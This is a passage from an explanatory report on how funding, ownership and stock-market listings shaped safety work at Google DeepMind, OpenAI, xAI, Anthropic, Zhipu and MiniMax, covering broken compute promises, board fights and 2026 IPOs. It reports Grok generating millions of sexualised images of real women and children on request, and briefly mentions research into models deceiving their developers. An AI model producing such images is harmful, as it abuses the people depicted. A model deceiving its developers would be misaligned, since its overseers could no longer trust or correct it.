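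DeepMind had also repeatedly said that it would never share patients' data with its parent company. In 2018 Google took control of Streams, DeepMind's app for hospital staff, which MIT Technology Review described as a weakening of that commitment. The transfer removed the separation the promise depended on, though it doesn't prove that Google misused any data.

DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for more independence. They suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense after it had invested so much. Its objection had some merit, since DeepMind lost £477m in 2019 alone and Google waived £1.1bn of DeepMind's debt that year.

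In spring 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over and that a board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to Fudzilla (2021). Google said that Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind founder who had moved to Google, was on the board, and DeepMind said that its chief operating officer would join. Nobody outside the companies seems to know whether the 2014 agreement was still in force by then, but if it was, DeepMind did not get the independence it wanted from it.

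Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023 and put Hassabis in charge of both. In February 2025 the company dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis co-wrote the blog post defending the new policy.

Safety research fared better than the 2014 terms. In August 2024 the leaders of Google DeepMind's AGI safety team wrote that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far that year, nearly doubling in under two years. They did not publish its budget or its share of Google's chips, and Google's other AI teams were growing too. Still, the team grew fastest after Google rejected DeepMind's bid for independence, so the 2014 terms probably had little effect on its growth. A rich owner can fund safety research without an enforceable promise to do so, but it can also stop.

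Critics have found more fault with Google's testing and disclosure. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety documentation for it about three weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking a transparency commitment it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI safety institute, had examined the model.

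### OpenAI's capped profit and Microsoft's money

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, but by 2019 they had concluded that it would need billions of dollars for computing. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

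The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could own stakes in it, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The subsidiary had around 100 employees in capabilities, safety and policy, but OpenAI did not say how many were in each group, and it promised no minimum for safety.

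Microsoft invested $1bn that year and much more in January 2023. Fortune (2023), whose reporters had seen documents about the later deal, wrote that OpenAI would in effect hand over control until Microsoft had recovered more than it invested. This describes the division of profits more accurately than the legal position, because Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board. However, OpenAI depended on computers that Microsoft supplied.

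Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified in May 2026 that the company had no other way to pay for its work. He was responding to a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). Altman's argument has some force for safety as well, because researchers who want to study the most capable models need a company that can afford to build them.

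Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified at the same trial about how she thought the money had changed the company. She said OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined in 2021 and later became more like a product company. According to NeuronFeed, she also testified that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. If so, an investor launching its own product bypassed the developer's safety process, and this would not have shown up in any budget.

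### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The 2019 structure was meant to give the directors this power. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86bn. Altman returned after about five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

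Safety may not have been the reason for Altman's dismissal. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded that worries about product safety had not led to the decision, but Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

Legal control turned out to be weaker than it looked. Mark Zuckerberg could outvote any investor at Meta but still had to care about the share price. OpenAI's directors held all the votes that mattered and had no shares to worry about, but the employees could leave and Microsoft could hire them.

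### The promise of 20%

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had set up a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company made its most specific safety promise, to give the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The promise was for much less than a fifth of OpenAI's future computing power. If the company had secured 100 units by July 2023, the promise would come to 20 units. If it then used 50 units in the following year and doubled its use each year after that, it would use 750 units over the four years, and the promise would be less than 3% of that total. OpenAI could also have counted some work outside the Superalignment team, because it promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence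 and said it expected many teams to contribute.

The team did not know how to interpret the promise either. One source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) listed several possibilities, such as 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips.

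Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, did not return to work after the crisis and resigned in May 2024. Leike resigned within days and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it, and moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

Ten months is about a fifth of the promised four years, so if OpenAI had spread the computing power evenly, the team would have been due around 4% by then. Falling far short of 20% does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The refused requests are stronger evidence, because a company that intended to deliver the full amount had little reason to keep turning the team down while it was so far below its allowance. Most of Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their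 shares, but Leike publicly supported part of their account. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, though it could have settled the matter by publishing how much computing power the team received.

Five sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever's influence, while another said it had existed from the start. Microsoft's large investment came before the promise, and OpenAI's conversion came long after the team ended, so neither is an obvious cause. ChatGPT's success probably mattered more, because OpenAI needed chips to serve its customers and train new products. But investors expected that success to pay them back, so their money may have added to the pressure.

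Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that the company had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They stressed rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw a possible benefit in moving the researchers from an isolated team into the main research division, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work beside the people building a model may influence it more, but people outside the company cannot count safety researchers once they are spread across the division.

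Fortune (2024) reported that more researchers left that summer, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, estimated that the staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. Departures are ambiguous evidence, however, and Schulman, for example, went to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment but said that OpenAI's leaders had supported such research. In October the company disbanded its AGI readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI.

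### How long OpenAI tested its models

OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post later reported that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week in May 2024. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers now had only days to examine new models, and OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient.

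As with moderation software, the shorter schedule is an improvement if automated tests find as many dangers as people did, and a small upgrade may need less testing than GPT-4 did. But OpenAI's rivals were releasing models every few weeks, so the company had a strong commercial reason to accept less thorough testing.

OpenAI was also sometimes willing to delay a release. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model that anyone could download and modify, saying it needed more safety tests. OpenAI released it on 5 August, about three weeks after the planned date. The delay may have lost the company some goodwill among developers.

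### The conversion of October 2025

By then, OpenAI had spent almost a year trying to change its structure again. Its December 2024 plan would have turned the business into a public benefit corporation and left a separate nonprofit to run charitable projects. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain, those projects had no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have gone to court to stop the plan. After they and many critics objected, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

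The conversion took effect on 28 October 2025. The main safety conditions, from the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), are these:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
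- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but may attend its board meetings.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's control or mission.
- Senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year.

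The rule that directors must ignore money on safety questions goes further than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance competing interests. The committee's power to stop a release was less of a concession, because the conversion preserved a safeguard that OpenAI already had. According to the California agreement, the committee's authority comes from a board decision of September 2024.

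In return, investors got rid of the cap on their profits. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the foundation's stake at 26% of the shares, worth about $130bn, and Microsoft's at roughly 27%. The foundation kept the right to appoint directors. Fortune (2026) confuses that right with shares when it describes the foundation as giving up 74% of its control. OpenAI argues that the foundation will have more money for its mission if the company does well. The foundation also has more to lose, because its stake would shrink by about $13bn if stopping a release lowered the company's value by a tenth.

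Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The board did try in 2023, but its failure supports his point. The foundation and the company also have nearly the same directors. At the conversion, only Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, sat on the foundation's board but not the company's, and a second director was to do the same within a year. OpenAI says shared directors prevent "fragmented governance", but they also mean that most of the people who oversee the company for the foundation help to run it.

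The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wanted the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

The 2025 agreements give outsiders little to verify. Neither sets a minimum for safety staff, computing power or testing time. The annual report that California requires must cover progress towards the mission, but not any particular spending. Nevada's judgment against Roblox is just as vague about staffing, but it does require an outside assessor.

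OpenAI announced with the conversion that its foundation would give $25bn towards health and AI safety, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). That is nearly a fifth of the value of the foundation's stake, but OpenAI did not say at the time how much would go to safety or by when. The money would come from the foundation's wealth, so OpenAI could meet the whole pledge without assigning more researchers or chips to making its own models safe.

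## 2026: SpaceX and Anthropic list their shares and OpenAI waits

SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, listed its shares in June and raised $75bn. Anthropic listed in November and raised $81.3bn before its banks took up extra shares. OpenAI drafted a registration document but postponed its listing. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, had already listed in Hong Kong in January. None of the five seems to have published what it spends on making its models safe, and the listings are too recent to have had much visible effect.

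| Event | Date in 2026 | Time passed by 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu and MiniMax list in Hong Kong | 8 and 9 January | 11 months |
| SpaceX buys xAI | 2 February | 10 months |
| SpaceX lists | June | about 6 months |
| Sam Altman explains why OpenAI is waiting | September | 2 to 3 months |
| OpenAI announces that it has dismissed three safety researchers | 9 October | 8 weeks |
| Anthropic lists | 19 November | 16 days |

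Musk dismissed half of Twitter's staff eight days after buying the company, but the effects of stock market listings have taken longer to appear. Etsy made its deep cuts two years after going public, and Bernstein measured the damage to research at listed companies over five years.

### How X returned to the stock market

Musk took Twitter off the stock market in 2022. In March 2025 xAI bought the company, by then called X, with shares in a deal that valued X at $33bn after subtracting about $12bn of debt. SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, then bought xAI, also with shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $250bn and SpaceX at $1tn. Musk ran the companies on both sides of each deal, so these prices are weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid.

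The $75bn that SpaceX raised in June is about six times the debt X brought to xAI. The cost of that debt may be one reason X cut its moderation team so deeply. SpaceX could now repay the loans and restore the moderation and safety engineering jobs with less than a fifth of what it raised.

The listing is therefore a useful test of why the team is small. X should start hiring again if debt was the main reason, but not if Musk simply prefers lighter moderation. The first European report to cover a full half-year after the listing is due around the end of February 2027.

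### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers requests publicly on X. At the end of December 2025, users began asking it to edit photographs of women and girls to show them in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, checked a sample of 20,000 Grok images and estimated that the chatbot had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is rougher because it is based on only about a hundred images in the sample.

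On 9 January X limited image requests on the platform to paying subscribers, which critics saw as charging for the abuse. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. Two days later, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. California's attorney general and the European Commission also opened investigations that month. Like Pornhub and Roblox, X tightened its rules once outsiders could punish it.

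The Washington Post reported that only two or three people had worked on AI safety at xAI for most of 2025. According to CNN, several members of the safety team left in the weeks before the images spread. xAI has not published a count, so the evidence comes mainly from former employees and unnamed sources. If these accounts are right, the team was tiny before SpaceX bought xAI and long before the listing. xAI, founded in 2023, had probably never built a large safety team, so the team's small size may not be the result of cuts.

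In its S-1, SpaceX told investors about the Grok chatbot's less restricted modes and about official inquiries into the sexualised images. It also reported a litigation reserve of roughly $530m. US accounting rules require a company to record a reserve when it considers a loss probable and can estimate the amount, so the figure reflects SpaceX's estimate of probable losses, not a worst case or a fine already imposed.

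Even if the whole amount concerned Grok, it would equal only 0.7% of what SpaceX raised. If a tenth of it did, that share could still have paid 50 safety researchers $1m each for a year.

An investor group complained about omissions from SpaceX's S-1. The complaint doesn't oblige SpaceX to change anything, but shareholders can sue later if a company left out facts that mattered to the share price. Match Group's shareholders are already suing over its safety record. The S-1 did disclose the size of the reserve, which xAI would not have had to publish as a private company. It was much less useful for judging prevention, because SpaceX does not appear to give a headcount or a budget for xAI's safety work.

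### What Anthropic sold

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. Their company, which makes the Claude models, filed confidentially for an IPO on 1 June 2026, published its S-1 on 26 October and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3bn. Its banks then used their option to buy another 147 million, which raised the total to $93.5bn. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26.0bn of shares in a private sale at the same price, according to Anthropic (2026). About $2.0bn of the money went to existing shareholders and the rest to the company, before fees.

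The shares in the private sale carry no general voting rights. Their owners still have some power, because Anthropic depends on several of them for chips or computing, much as OpenAI depended on Microsoft in 2023.

### How Anthropic divides power

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's governance as "novel" and sets out five classes of shares. Only Class A was for sale to the public.

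| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | Up to 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

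Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so even before any of these votes, its directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

The law doesn't specify how much weight each deserves. Delaware's courts will generally accept a decision by directors who were informed and had no personal stake in it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2m worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, $2m is about 24,000 Anthropic shares, and plenty of investment funds own that many. A member of the public harmed by a model would need other grounds to sue.

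Public benefit status therefore lets directors give up profit for safety without requiring them to spend any particular amount. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly" (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). There are few precedents, and the other listed public benefit companies, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, are far smaller.

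The Long-Term Benefit Trust decides who most of the directors are. It has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, and it can appoint and remove four of the board's seven members. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees in office at the time of the filing:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
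- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October

None of them is known mainly for AI safety research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

The trust can also lose its board majority when one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and an investors' representative. The chief executive could break a tie, so the trust's directors would have lost if the board had divided along those lines. The trust could restore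 its majority by filling the empty seat.

The founders' single Class F share lets them outvote all other shareholders on almost everything else that shareholders decide, including the election of the other three directors, and issuing more stock can't dilute that power. The seven founders each hold about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly 10% of the company, and Lichtenberg reports that they could give away 98% of their shares and keep control.

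If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If Class A shareholders supported a proposal by 60% to 40%, the founders' 50.1% would also split 60 to 40, and the proposal would pass. This is the only ordinary situation in which public investors decide the outcome. The Class F share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that owns it. The trust would then be the most powerful single body.

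The founders' extra votes were new. They were meant to help insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The Class F share makes a campaign like Starboard's at Match Group almost hopeless, since an activist couldn't replace even one director without the founders or the trust. A hostile buyer would face the same obstacle. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors had felt bound to accept Musk's high offer whatever they thought of him. Anthropic's directors could lawfully weigh other interests, and its founders could vote against a sale.

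At the last step, according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In June, Fortune (2026) described an earlier arrangement in which a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust's role. If both accounts are right, the power to override the trust has moved, at least partly, from outside investors to people who work at the company. Those people know more about its models than investors such as pension funds do, but unlike the trustees, they own shares. OpenAI's employees forced the board to reverse itself in 2023 without a formal vote, so Anthropic may only have formalized a power that its staff would have had anyway.

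### Who could stop a dangerous release

If Anthropic's executives wanted to release a model that the trustees thought too dangerous, the trustees couldn't forbid it. Anthropic's S-1 gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They would have to persuade or replace the directors they had appointed, and the board would then have to overrule or dismiss the executives. This could take weeks, while a company can release a model in an afternoon.

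In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, said he had not seen any explicit rule that such a decision must go to the board. The board can presumably intervene anyway, because it supervises management, but the structure lacks a named body with the job of saying no to a release.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation can, at least on paper, step in over safety problems. Stokel-Walker explains that the chief executive or someone he designates still makes ordinary decisions, after advice from an internal safety group, so the committee has to notice a problem before it can act.

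Anthropic's arrangement does much more to limit investors' control than to make its managers careful. Mark Zuckerberg's votes let him hire safety staff when Facebook's share price fell in 2018, but they also let him end US fact-checking in 2025 without anyone else's approval. Anthropic's founders have similar freedom, though they have to agree among themselves and work with a board whose members they mostly don't choose.

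### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic doesn't appear to disclose its safety spending in the S-1. Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing covers the company's cash, revenue and computing commitments but doesn't report a safety budget. Researchers will therefore have no published baseline for comparing spending before and after the listing, much as they have none for Facebook's 2012 listing.

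Anthropic warned investors about many risks in its filing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and argues for a second prospectus addressed to the public. This is partly a complaint about the form, since an S-1 is meant to protect people who buy shares. But nobody else requires a comparably detailed document, and a developer that believes its technology could kill large numbers of people could have voluntarily included more about the risks to them.

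In its registration document, Anthropic mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks it did so briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thinks this was because the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. Lawyers prefer cautious language in these documents, so the tone is weak evidence that Anthropic's beliefs changed and better evidence of what it expected investors to welcome.

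Safety is part of how Anthropic presents itself to these investors. On the cover of the S-1, it links its public benefit status to its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which have reason to pay for a model that doesn't leak their data or delete their files. That gives the company a commercial motive for safety work its customers can notice. Research on whether a future model might deceive its developers is harder to sell, because customers can't tell this year whether it succeeded.

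Anthropic made a conditional offer on "Pacing the Frontier", its name for controlling how quickly the most capable models advance. Mowshowitz reads the offer as meaning that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others do, but will accept the rest only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also told investors that its business would lose to rivals unless it achieved "closing the loop", meaning using AI to develop better AI.

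These positions are logically consistent, because a company can want every developer to slow down and still move fast while the others do. In practice, investors are left with a plan to go faster, and the offer to slow down depends on competitors and governments.

It would also be expensive for Anthropic to slow down alone. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800bn and its cash before the IPO at $131bn. With the IPO and the private sale, the company would have had about $249bn, less than a third of what it has promised to spend. The rest has to come from customers or new investors. Revenue rose 45% from the second quarter to $16.8bn in the third, but Mowshowitz called the growth disappointing.

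Anthropic has given 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, and each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their stake. At $83 a share, the fund's holding is worth about $70bn. As with the OpenAI Foundation's $25bn pledge, none of this money has to be spent on safety work for the company's own models.

### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic made its biggest change to its safety commitments in February 2026, eight months before it published the S-1. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised not to train or release more dangerous models until it had safeguards to match, even if that meant pausing alone. The third version of the policy dropped this as a firm commitment. Anthropic would now consider delaying a model if it believed it was ahead of other developers and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

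The company also promised regular reports on the risks of its models, outside review of some of those reports, and a public list of safety goals. Outsiders can check whether a risk report has appeared, whereas they couldn't test the earlier promise to pause until a pause became necessary. But the old policy would have mattered most when a rival was level or ahead and the safeguards weren't ready, and the new policy leaves open what the company would do then.

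Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made no sense to take on such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that governments had not acted as it had hoped in 2023, and that the science of testing models was less settled than it had expected.

The coming IPO may be another reason. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare for one, and a promise to stop work indefinitely would be awkward to explain to new shareholders. However, no document or witness seems to connect the two. Competition would have made the promise harder to keep at a private company too, and OpenAI shortened its testing periods without listing its shares.

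There is also evidence that Anthropic would still accept some losses and risk a less smooth listing. In the same month, it refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors and a contract worth up to $200m. In August a federal court in California ruled the designation unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, published by an investment-research site.

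But these limits covered how a customer could use a model. They didn't require Anthropic to delay a new model, and a delay could cost far more.

### Investors who asked Anthropic to wait

Some of the investors who wrote to Anthropic before its listing wanted more caution, unlike those who had pressed Meta, Alphabet and Match Group to cut costs. Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, urged the company to pause its IPO until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. His office helps to manage city employees' pensions. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, also urged caution.

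Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026) reports that Democratic officials in five states asked Anthropic how it reconciled its warnings of catastrophe with its plan to list its shares. Anthropic usually answers that powerful AI is coming anyway and that careful developers should be among the leaders, which takes a lot of money.

Anthropic went ahead with its listing on schedule. Pension funds can invest across the whole economy, so a disaster at one AI company could cost them more through their other holdings than they would gain from its shares. They therefore have a financial reason to care about safety that a hedge fund with a large stake in a single company may lack. But the Class F share protects the founders from investors who might demand more safety as well as those who might demand less.

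### Why OpenAI postponed its listing

On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, a week after Anthropic did the same. In September Altman said that safety made this an "ill-advised moment" to list.

He may well mean it. A listed company has to reassure investors every quarter, and a developer that expects to postpone releases or report alarming test results might prefer to do so while it is still privately held. Waiting also has disadvantages for OpenAI, because staff can't freely sell their shares and Anthropic reached the stock market first.

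But OpenAI had other reasons to wait. It had raised about $120bn privately in the spring, so it could afford to wait. SpaceX and Anthropic together asked investors for nearly $195bn in six months, which may have made investors less willing to buy into a third enormous offering. Musk's planned appeal in his lawsuit could also deter investors, who dislike buying shares in a company while there is a dispute about who should control it.

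OpenAI's structure may also lower the price of its shares, because its nonprofit foundation can put safety ahead of shareholders' returns. A critic quoted by Fortune in June said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI went back to the state attorneys general and asked them to change the terms of its 2025 conversion. Such a request would be stronger evidence of a conflict between listing and safety than anything Altman has said about the timing.

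Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well OpenAI is governed because it has to publish so little. In a public S-1, OpenAI would have to describe its legal disputes, its safety risks and the terms of its main contracts. Postponing the listing for the sake of safety also postpones the most detailed account of safety that OpenAI would legally have to give, though the company could publish much of it now.

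### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press (October 2026), the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

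Part of the dispute concerns METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

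Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may have a legitimate rule about confidential information and enforce it more harshly against people who have annoyed its managers.

Preparing for a listing can make a company stricter about leaks, because securities law restricts what it may say while offering shares. OpenAI had submitted a draft S-1 four months earlier, so its lawyers may have been unusually nervous. This is speculation, and companies with no plans to list also dismiss people for leaking.

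Three jobs are a small part of OpenAI's safety staff, and the company could fill them within weeks. But outside testers depend on employees to tell them how a model was trained and which tests it failed. If the remaining staff now hesitate before answering testers' questions, the damage could still be large, and headcount figures would not show it.

### Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong

Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models, listed on 8 January and raised about $560m. MiniMax, from Shanghai, listed the next day and raised about $620m. Together they raised about 1% as much as Anthropic did in November.

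Neither company seems to have published a figure for safety staff, safety computing or testing time, either in its prospectus or since. MiniMax reported spending about $180m on research and development in the first nine months of 2025, more than three times its revenue. As with the US developers, investors can't tell how much of that went to safety. Hong Kong's exchange requires listed companies to report every year on subjects such as product safety and customer privacy, but it doesn't require AI developers to report how many people work on alignment.

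Both companies had joined the voluntary pledge that AI developers made at the Seoul summit in 2024. It committed them to publish a framework explaining which risks they would treat as intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing one. Neither appears to have published a framework before listing, which suggests that the scrutiny of an IPO does not reliably make developers fill such gaps.

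Chinese law probably affects their spending more than their shareholders do. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to control what their models produce, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These duties apply to both listed and private companies. They include guarding against fraud and harm to children but also censoring political content, so even a published "safety" budget would be hard to compare with Anthropic's.

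MiniMax also has some of the problems of a social platform. About a third of its revenue in those nine months came from Talkie and its Chinese version, apps in which people chat with AI characters. These apps need moderators and protections for children as well as research on the underlying models. As a listed company, MiniMax now has to publish regular accounts, but unless it reports these costs separately, readers could miss a cut to moderation as easily as they could in Roblox's accounts.

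## Which causes of the platform record also operate at AI developers

Seven pressures explain most of what happened to safety spending at platforms, and all of them exist in some form at AI developers. SpaceX has the fastest-growing debt and the most concentrated control. Anthropic depends most on business customers, and OpenAI has made the most promises to public officials.

| Pressure | SpaceX (xAI and X) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
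|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | Large and growing | Mainly contracts to buy computing | Mainly contracts to buy computing |
| Earnings | Quarterly results | Quarterly results | Private investors |
| Control | Elon Musk | Seven founders and a trust | A nonprofit foundation |
| Customers who can leave | Advertisers, subscribers, computing customers | Mostly businesses | Consumers and businesses |
| Legal liability | Inquiries and claims over Grok | Future shareholder and customer claims | Claims by users and their families |
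| Regulation | State laws, and EU law for X | State laws | State laws and agreements with two attorneys general |
| Staff who can resign | A very small safety team | More than 5,000 employees | Employees who reversed a board decision in 2023 |

### Debt and computing contracts

After Musk's purchase, Twitter's interest bill was nearly a quarter of its revenue. SpaceX's interest burden is lighter so far. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) cites an analyst's forecast that the company's debt will rise from $50.7bn in 2025 to $350bn in 2029. *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays reports of a proposed $40bn financing for Nvidia chips, with expected yields of 7.75% to 8.3%. SpaceX has not announced the deal.

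At 7.75% interest, $50.7bn of debt would cost $3.9bn a year, or about 7% of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The forecast $350bn of debt would cost $27bn a year. SpaceX would then need roughly twice its present revenue to keep its interest costs below Twitter's as a share of revenue, which is possible for a company whose revenue rose 161% in a year.

Dismissing xAI's few safety researchers would save almost nothing compared with sums like these. Debt is more likely to affect how SpaceX uses its chips. SpaceX leases computing to Anthropic and Google, and it can't rent out the chips that xAI uses for safety experiments.

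Anthropic's contracts to buy computing power are somewhat like debt, because the company may have to pay even if sales disappoint. But Twitter was losing money when it took on its loans, whereas Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9bn in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The contracts would threaten safety spending if revenue stopped growing before the largest payments were due.

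### Earnings pressure

In June, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a stronger model first. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76tn at the end of its first day of trading but closer to $1tn by 28 November.

Meta and Match Group cut safety staff after their shares collapsed, but Facebook kept hiring after its shares fell in 2018, probably because its revenue was still growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in one quarter, so for now it resembles Facebook in 2018.

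OpenAI reportedly cut its testing time from months to days while it was a private company with no obligation to report quarterly results, so competition can evidently create much of the pressure that people fear from the stock market.

### Control by founders and trustees

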